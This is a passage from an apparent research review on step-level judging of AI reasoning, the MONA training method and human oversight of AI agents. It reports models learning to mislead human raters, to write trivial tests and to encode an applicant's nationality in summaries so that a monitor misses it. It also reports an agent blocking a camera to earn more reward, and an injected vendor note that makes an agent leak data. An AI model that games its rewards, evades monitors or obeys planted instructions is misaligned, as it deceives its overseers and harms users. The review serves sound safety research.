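*ProcessBench* also reports how often solutions with the right final answer contain a wrong step. The share was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% for two harder sets, and 51.8% for the hardest, Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, a program that checks only final answers would therefore give about half of its rewards to flawed reasoning.

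According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the process reward models of the time generally did worse on this test than ordinary language models asked to criticise each step. The reward models' training labels were one likely reason. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of labels: a model's completions, another model's direct judgment of each step, and the human labels of PRM800K.

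| Source of the labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when choosing the best of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at judging steps and used the least data, but it was the worst at choosing solutions. This reversal depends on a difference of one percentage point, and all three models did worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps. Choosing one of these counts as a success, so a model that fails to penalize the flaws scores higher on that test than it should.

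The fairest comparison is between completions and a model's judgment, because both methods labelled the same solutions. The human labels were for different solutions from a different generator, which may account for part of their lead. Still, the results by difficulty are what one would expect if completions measure what the completer can finish. On grade-school problems, the model trained on completions scored 74.0 and the one trained on human labels scored 68.2. On Omni-MATH, the scores were 19.8 and 44.3, and the model trained on completions found the first mistake in 12% of the flawed solutions and accepted only 54% of the correct ones.

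Zhang and colleagues improved the automatic labels by keeping a solution only if the labels from completions and from the judging model put the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it did about as well as one trained on all of the judging model's labels.

Labels from completions also did poorly in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), where they led to an average F1 of only 27.7 and another kind of automatic label did better. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to train a process reward model without any step labels, using a language model's existing ability to evaluate solutions. But in the comparisons in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on large numbers of step labels still had the best overall result.

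*GPRM* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model must find the earliest critical error in agents' attempts at simulated household tasks, online shopping and research questions. A critical error is probably harder to define than a false line in a proof, because it depends on whether the agent could still have recovered from the mistake.

### Judging frontier proofs

Many of the problems in *ProcessBench* are fairly easy by today's standards. *Hard2Verify* uses 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which have no short answer to check. Three leading models of 2025 wrote solutions, and annotators, most with advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in them. Like Uesato's labellers, the annotators had reference solutions.

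*Hard2Verify* reports two averages for each judge, from which one can work out the hit rate and the false alarm rate. These are the results for five of the models it tested as judges.

| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% |

The weaker judges raised few false alarms only because they accepted nearly everything. Llama's F1 for finding the first error was 58.0 on *ProcessBench* but 2.5 here. The best process reward model, which Zhang's team trained, fell from 78.3 to 37.3.

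Even GPT-5's hit rate slightly overstates how well it finds mistakes. The annotators also marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so a judge that found the first mistake could easily find the rest. GPT-5's F1 was 70 when it had to name the first wrong step, compared with 86 when it judged all the steps.

The judges' hit rates roughly follow their ability to solve hard problems. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote only four fully correct solutions out of 72 and missed more than half of the wrong steps. *Hard2Verify* suggests that a judge may need a certain level of solving ability. The ranking and Lu and colleagues' finding that better solvers tended to be better checkers fit that idea, but general improvements in a model could raise both abilities without one depending on the other.

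GPT-5, Gemini and Claude also all caught Claude's mistakes more easily than those of the two stronger models. A judge's hit rate on work at its own level therefore probably overstates how well it would supervise a stronger system, as in the earlier calculation of how errors accumulate.

One relatively strong judge, Seed-OSS-36B, repeatedly accepted claims that lacked enough support. It approved a solution in which Gemini proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held for all inputs, and another in which Claude divided a proof into cases and dealt with only one of them. The students in Selden and Selden's study had similar trouble noticing a missing reason when the algebra around it was correct.

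OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B judged steps better when it thought more, with its F1 rising from 61 at low effort to 75 at high effort. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments hardly helped. Voting removes random errors, so this suggests that the model kept making the same mistakes.

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 can solve much harder mathematics, so they would almost certainly score higher. But their proofs are also harder to judge, and a fixed set of solutions from 2025 cannot show whether judging has kept up with them.

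### Can training do without step labels?

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, learned mathematics mainly from rules that checked its final answers and their format. It reached about the same level as OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek's developers had tried process reward models early in the project and given up on them. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also reported that using a model to reward steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the system learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, and that retraining the judge takes extra work.

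DeepSeek's success shows that developers don't need step labels to train a strong reasoner when they can check answers automatically. DeepSeek's evidence that step labels cannot work is weaker, because it comes from one team's early attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports that R1-Zero, an earlier version trained by rewarding answers, mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to read. The developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

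There is also a theoretical case against step labels. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that under certain conditions, learning from results alone is only modestly harder than learning from step labels, even though a single score for 100 steps doesn't show which steps led to it.

They consider a fixed set of N runs, each with H steps. Every step earns some reward, but the learner sees only the total for each run. The learner considers M possible rules for rewarding steps and picks the one whose totals fit the data best. It then uses this rule to predict the average total of a new policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction is off by at most a constant times

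H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

Here C measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio, across all steps and positions, of how often the new policy takes a step in a position to how often the data contain that step there.

C concerns single steps, not whole runs. Suppose a task has 20 stages with two options at each, and the past runs chose at random. A new policy that always takes the first option takes each of its steps twice as often as the past runs did, so C is 2. But only about one past run in a million would have made all 20 of those choices. Before this result, the standard way to reason about totals used the ratio for whole runs, which here is 2²⁰.

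If two steps always occur together in the data, the learner can't tell which of them earned the reward and may credit the wrong one. This does no harm, because any policy that the data cover will also take them together. If the steps sometimes occur apart, the learner can work out the difference from the totals.

The theorem assumes that the runs come independently from one fixed policy, so it doesn't cover a model that keeps generating new data as it learns. It also assumes that the true rule is among the M candidates and that the data contain every step the new policy might take. The equivalence ignores factors that grow as a power of the task's length, H. For the same accuracy, the bound on the number of runs grows with H³, so a task twice as long may need eight times as many runs.

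Language models fit the theorem poorly for another reason. The 20-stage example works because runs that made different choices still arrive at the same positions. A language model's position is normally all the text it has written so far, so once two solutions differ, they never reach the same position again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage of single steps is then essentially the coverage of whole runs. Outcome data may still be nearly as good as step data, but only because the guarantee can be too weak to be useful for either.

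The theorem also takes the total reward as the goal. If that reward is for a correct final answer, a learner can earn full reward with invalid steps, as in many of the *ProcessBench* solutions. The result therefore has little bearing on proofs, where the steps themselves must be correct.

Jia and colleagues also examine rewards derived from completions. They use Kakade and Langford's lemma to prove that training on the advantage of each step, the change it makes to the completer's chance of success, leads to the best policy. Rewarding the chance of success after each step, as Math-Shepherd's soft labels would, can lead to a worse policy.

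Suppose a task has two steps. After first step A, the completer would succeed 60% of the time, but one possible second step guarantees success. After first step B, it would succeed 90% of the time, whichever second step follows. Adding up the chances gives 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 for the best path through A and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for B, so training would favour B even though that path through A always succeeds. If the completer's chance at the start is 70%, the advantages add up to 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, so A correctly ranks first.

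## Training an AI to earn approval for each step

Developers can also train the performer on the judge's verdicts, so that it learns to take whatever steps the judge rates highly, including bad steps that he can't recognise. A hit rate measured on ordinary work doesn't account for this, because nobody chose the mistakes in that work with the judge in mind.

The invented judge flagged 70 of 100 bad steps and accepted 80% of 900 good ones. Suppose one of the 30 bad steps he missed is of a kind he never flags. That kind makes up only one step in 1,000, so it hardly matters at first. Suppose also that each round of training makes every kind of step more or less common in proportion to how often he accepts it. The unflagged kind then grows by a quarter relative to the good steps each round, and after 31 rounds it makes up about half of all steps. By then his hit rate has fallen from 70% to almost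 zero, even though he judges exactly as he did before.

The outcome would be better if some good steps were so clearly good that the judge always accepted them, because training would favour those steps just as strongly. The danger is therefore greatest when good work is hard for the performer to produce or hard for the judge to recognise.

### People's error rates before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on people. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually first train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train a language model to get high scores from the reward model.

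In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, which they could do by running it on their own test cases.

| Task and source of the reward | Human verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
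| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% before training, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 18.3 points more after training |

In the first row, the hit rate fell from 59% to 35%. People choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how many were correct. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests.

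The models were small and are now long out of date, and three minutes is far too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about careful judges or current systems. People also rated whole answers, not steps in a longer task. But a model that gives one answer and gets one rating is in effect taking a single step, so the result is a warning for anyone who plans to train on step approval.

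A more recent study, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarded models only for how far they changed a receiver's beliefs. Misaligned behaviour increased substantially, because the reward favoured whatever shifted beliefs most, whether or not it was fair. The researchers could improve both conduct and persuasiveness by guiding the model's strategy, starting from a stronger model and including alignment in the reward. This helps a judge who knows which tactics to penalise, but it helps less against tactics he doesn't recognise.

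### The case for approving steps

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which would take the action their overseer would rate most highly, instead of the action expected to produce the best result. He wanted to give the AI no reason to pursue a result by means its overseer would reject.

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, made a broader case for judging the process an AI follows. Someone wondering whether iron supplements would help him can trust a review of the research if each stage of the review makes sense, without waiting to see what happens to his health. For long-term research or policy, data on results may be too expensive or impossible to collect. Where results can be measured, tampering with the measurement may be easier for a sufficiently capable system than doing the work.

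They conceded that there is strong pressure in the other direction. Once developers tune every part of a system for the final result, the parts may stop doing the jobs people assigned to them. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had already beaten those built from understandable parts.

Rewarding individual steps does not by itself remove the incentive to game the result. Developers who train on step labels normally still add up the rewards from the whole task, so a step that the judge rated poorly can become more common if it leads to higher rewards later.

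### Rewarding only the present step

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned Christiano's idea into a training method that blocks this route. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meaning short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge. Approval here is a score, not just a yes or no.

Let s₁ be the current position, a₁ the step the agent takes there, and r the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the steps that maximise

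r(s₁, a₁) + E[γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …]

where E is the average over what may happen next, and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA looks for the step that maximises

rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + rᴬ(s₁, a₁)

Here rᴵ is any immediate reward, and rᴬ is the judge's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The judge must make this estimate without seeing what the step led to, which rules out labels based on completed solutions, such as Math-Shepherd's.

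Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. In this example, with invented rewards, weak tests earn 0.8, and the program that follows earns 1.0 because the tests are easy to pass. Thorough tests earn 0.9, but the program earns only 0.6. Ordinary training favours weak tests because their total is 1.8, compared with 1.5 for thorough tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests themselves, 0.8 and 0.9, so it favours thorough tests. This works even if the judge doesn't suspect a scheme, as long as he rates the thorough tests slightly higher.

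Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current position, reward and approval, but none to influence later ones. It can still carry out long plans if each step looks useful to the judge. But it also has an incentive to mislead the judge about the current step, as happened in Wen's experiment.

### Results in three settings

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings where they knew that cheating would be rewarded. In the first, which resembled the example above, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem. Another copy rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered enough cases. The model then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests.

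With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA led to a lower measured reward but better programs. Both methods gave the same reward for each step, so the difference came from whether the training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

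This success depended on the rater. David Lindner, who worked on the project, suggests in an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that the rater probably had a slight preference for thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. Without that preference, weak and thorough tests would have scored about the same, and MONA would have given the model no incentive either to start or to stop writing weak tests.

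In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's decisions changed too, so the summaries must have carried the information in a hidden form. The MONA model scored about 70%, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions. The monitor gave both models penalties close to zero, so a supervisor who relied on it could not have told them apart.

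The third setting was a small grid on which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The task ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box earns one point, so an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two boxes and double its reward. As the approval for each step, the researchers used the expected future reward of an expert that pushes in only one box, even when the camera is blocked.

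In this setting, the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the training looked. With one step, as in MONA, the agent did what they wanted. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval scores, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons. Lindner told Filan that he was surprised how little the errors mattered.

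The experiments show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work in practice. Two of the tasks had only two steps, and the longer one was a toy problem. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because today's risks are limited and the method may reduce performance.

### Foresight about a single action

To catch a scheme spread over many steps, a judge has to connect the steps and understand their purpose. MONA only requires him to rate the scheme's first move lower than an honest alternative, which is easier. He can often do this because the first move looks odd or pointless, like pushing a box in front of a camera. The method still works if he gives the move a low score merely because it puzzles him.

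Random mistakes in his scores are fairly harmless, because they seldom favour the first move of a scheme consistently. Lindner thinks biased mistakes could be more serious, although he expects few of them to reward such moves by accident. Wen's results give some reason for caution, because they show that training can lead a model to exploit biases in human judgment when doing so increases its reward within one step.

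MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming setting, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that people can usually detect and fix single-step cheating more easily than a multi-step scheme, which is plausible if the steps are small. Lindner suggests making each step as large as possible without giving the model room to cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For a capable system, the largest such step may be quite small.

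There is also no guarantee that looking fewer steps ahead is safer or that looking further ahead gives better results. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths. One yields rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and, by luck, ends with 91. One that looks two steps ahead takes the second and ends with −91, while one that looks three steps ahead also takes the first.

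### Good steps that a weaker judge would reject

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good step if the judge can't see why it is good. By the performance difference lemma, if approval measures the judge's own chances of finishing the task, the agent will do at least as well as the judge would. But it may do much worse than it could, like the expert who had to follow a weaker judge's choice of move.

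How far the agent can surpass the judge depends on how much better the judge is at recognising the right steps than at finding them. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and the judge finds the right step 80% of the time by himself but picks it out 95% of the time when an AI shows him the options. He would complete the task 11% of the time alone, while an agent that has learned to take the steps he would pick would complete it 60% of the time. If the final result can be measured perfectly, ordinary training might bring this close to 100%.

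A judge like the chess engine Crafty would gain nothing in this way, since it already considers every legal move.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (Byrnes, 2023) discusses an earlier version of this idea, as described by Holden Karnofsky. Byrnes agrees that it solves the problem it is meant to solve, in which training rewards small, unnoticed attempts to gain power and so encourages larger ones. But he thinks it will make advanced AI much less capable, perhaps unable to do anything significant. His main complaint is that a judge would fail to reward some useful steps.

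Some steps make sense only to somebody who has followed the whole project. An AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This could be an excellent question, but a judge who hasn't worked on the design can't easily tell it from a thousand similar questions that would waste time. To judge it properly, he might have to redo much of the project.

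Steps that gather information are harder still to judge, because their value depends on what the AI doesn't know. Byrnes imagines an AI that asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225, saying it is unsure about a rule. It may already know the rule and be saying whatever earns a good rating. The judge can reward questions that seem likely to help, but can't reliably reward the ones that resolve the AI's actual doubts.

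Lindner replies that people can recognise much better work than they can produce. When he advises students, he often sees a research proposal he would never have thought of and immediately knows somebody should pursue it. He thinks such feedback could train an AI to do research much better than he does. Judges could also work in teams, take longer over each rating or ask the AI to explain its step, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations give it another opportunity to mislead.

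Byrnes's standard also seems too strict for language models. He requires a judge who could pick the one useful proposal out of a thousand or even a million that look similar. A model that has already learned from human writing proposes mostly sensible steps, so training depends less on the judge's ratings. Byrnes himself warns that his argument assumes a different type of AI and may not apply to language models. In the loan setting, the model included useful facts in its summary even though nothing rewarded it for doing so. But the applications were short and the summaries could be any length, and Lindner would expect worse results with long documents and a strict limit on summary length.

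Byrnes's last example is AlphaGo's move 37, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure, partly because Lee Sedol took the move seriously and thought hard about his reply. Filan says that some opening moves programs discovered looked wrong to people at first, but made sense once people played out about ten more moves of a game that typically lasts around 200. A judge with time to look that far ahead would reject fewer good moves.

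He proposed training a Go program on the ratings of a judge as strong as a good amateur, and testing how much stronger than the judge the program became. This would measure the lost performance, at least for one game. Lindner liked the proposal and guessed that the program could become significantly superhuman while missing some exceptional moves.

### How results get back into approval

A developer who finds the judge too restrictive can give him better forecasts. But the more the forecasts depend on what the agent will actually achieve, the closer MONA comes to ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

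| How the judge scores a step | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Imagines finishing the task himself | He rejects steps that he couldn't build on |
| Estimates how useful the step is if the agent continues | He rejects steps whose use he can't see |
| Asks a research team or a prediction market | They may foresee success without revealing that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task himself in a simulator | The agent may steer him into completing a scheme |
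| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent may learn any scheme that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

One experiment tested a version of the fourth method in the loan setting. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as the approval score. The model being trained soon learned to influence the frozen copy, and its decisions again depended on nationality.

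Byrnes's objection leaves the developer to choose between a judge who relies on his own understanding, which limits what the agent can learn, and one who relies on results, which lets the agent learn to cheat. The second method in the table is a compromise that Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right one in many cases.

According to Filan, the judges most at risk are those who foresee that a step will work but not how. A judge who doesn't foresee that it will work gives it no extra credit, and one who sees that it will work by cheating gives it a low score. But a judge may approve of an AI setting up a company because he can predict its profits, without realising that they will come from something shady. Or the AI may hand part of the task to another program, and the judge may check the program's goal without being able to predict its methods.

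Lindner accepts that a prediction market could fail in this way, but finds it hard to think of a plausible story in which an ordinary human judge would. That seems optimistic. People often expect a plan to work because its author's earlier plans did, as when the voters against Kasparov followed Irina Krush. MONA requires the judge to assess the step itself, but a judge who approves steps because the AI usually succeeds is relying on its track record. Past results then affect his ratings, even if he never sees the result of the current step.

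Heath (2026) followed up on the camera task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, varying how approval is constructed. He first confirmed the original contrast using data Farquhar's team had released. The agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. With MONA it never cheated, and it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. He then replaced the perfect approval scores with scores that had random or systematic errors, or that came from a trained classifier.

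The best agent trained with a classifier never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He also trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each arrangement once.

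The classifier also had an advantage that a real judge might lack. It calculated the approval score by estimating how likely each step was to belong to intended behaviour and subtracting how likely it was to belong to cheating. Somebody must therefore have been able to identify cheating in the training examples, but MONA is meant to work when nobody can do so.

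## People overseeing AI agents step by step

The judge's only job in the MONA experiments was to score steps. In everyday use, an agent's judge is usually the person who gave it the task and wanted to spend the time on something else.

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from a company's records. The agent may first propose a plan, which she can change or approve. While it works, it produces a *trace*, a list of its actions that often includes reasons and screenshots. Before some actions, such as deleting a table, it displays a *permission prompt* and waits for her answer. When it finishes, she can inspect the records.

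Approval prompts come closest to requiring a judgment of a single step, but they usually provide the least information for making it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most of these prompts show a raw command on one line, while plans and file edits get fuller displays. Even a short command can hide what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

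### What developers check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers put most of their effort into the beginning of a task, when they wrote instructions and worked out a plan with the agent, and the end, when they reviewed the code. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

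Reviewing was hard because there was a lot of code and the reviewers hadn't written it. Each correction could also change other parts of the program, so they felt they had to review everything again. Many took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan and judged the plan instead of the code. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent.

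Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably the riskiest of these habits, because people stop checking where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, reviewed every line of a feature written in it, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer if they agreed, which is sensible only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

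People also checked more carefully when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Interviews like these can't measure how many mistakes go unnoticed with each approach.

### Approving, automating and interrupting

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. They may read plans more carefully, or a plan may contain more to disagree with than a routine command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically.

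People become more likely to let an agent work without approving its actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

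That is plausible, but people may interrupt more without supervising more closely, because someone who used to object at a prompt now has to interrupt instead. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of this measures how many bad steps people missed.

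Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This means the overseer doesn't have to notice every ambiguity, but it doesn't help when the agent makes a mistake without registering any uncertainty.

Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were involved less often where the work was harder to judge. Claude could see only part of each system, and some companies may review the work later.

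*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). These figures don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because people don't file reports when it does no harm.

### Dangerous requests planted among ordinary ones

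To estimate how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers rejected it 143 times, a hit rate of 13.6%. The automated classifier that Claude Code now uses in place of most prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

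Adding a human check to the classifier would have helped very little, because the testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They rejected 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and it gives no false alarm rate for either judge in this test. People reject only 3% of prompts in ordinary use, so their false alarm rate can't be much above 3%, but the classifier's could be higher. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands,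 and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that it stops attacks through malicious instructions.

A harder kind of request looks harmless unless the judge knows what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy individual invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine. As with the change to the shop's stock function, the judge has to connect the step with information he isn't shown.

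Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
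| The same facts, with a summary of the action's combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary's advantage over the log could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people wrongly approved 7 of 30 requests whether they saw the summary or the log.

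Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe, about 19 out of 20 rejections would be wrong, whether people saw the shortest display or the summary. Those who saw the summary would still stop many more unsafe requests.

Letting people set rules in advance can also spare them repeated decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and another relied on automatic review by a model. A third group set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

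The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the people who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the automatic review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the system asked, they usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, so fewer prompts don't automatically mean more careful answers. The groups' systems differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why the rules did worse. Perhaps people felt they had already dealt with the danger.

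The people in Yan's and Hossain's experiments did far better than Anthropic's testers. The dangers weren't the same, but attention probably explains much of the difference. The participants in the experiments only had to judge requests, whereas the testers also had code to finish.

### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent's finished code appears to work. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In each task, the agent wrote a function, and the participant could read, run or change it, or question the agent. Participants could submit the function only after it passed automatic checks, which they knew covered just the basics.

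The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks and visibly failed the checks in two others. In the remaining two it had a *silent defect*, an error that the visible checks miss and only closer inspection reveals. For example, one function was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

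Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they were wrong as when they were right, so a supervisor could not have used it to decide which work to check again. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more useful, because people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other tended to say they had been more thorough on the one they fixed.

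Participants did some checking of their own in all but six cases, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. Often, though, they just reran an example or asked the agent to check its work. They examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases and resolved the defect in 26 of them, compared with only two of the other 31. Five times, a participant produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

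Skill seemed to help. The six self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups were small. The beginners resolved two of 12 defects, and one more would have raised their rate to 25%. Participants rated their own skill, and nobody tested whether they could have written the functions unaided. The trend fits the chess experiments, but it is weak evidence of how closely the ability to judge work is tied to the ability to do it. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

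A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty, but they call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, people did no better after a visible failure than before one.

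They improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions performed. In the second half, they chose more relevant tests and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement could be due to practice with the tasks.

### Answers from a process that looks reasonable

Someone who asks an agent to look something up on the web usually has no tests to run on the answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking such work by Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

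In the first study, participants could watch the agent and intervene. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

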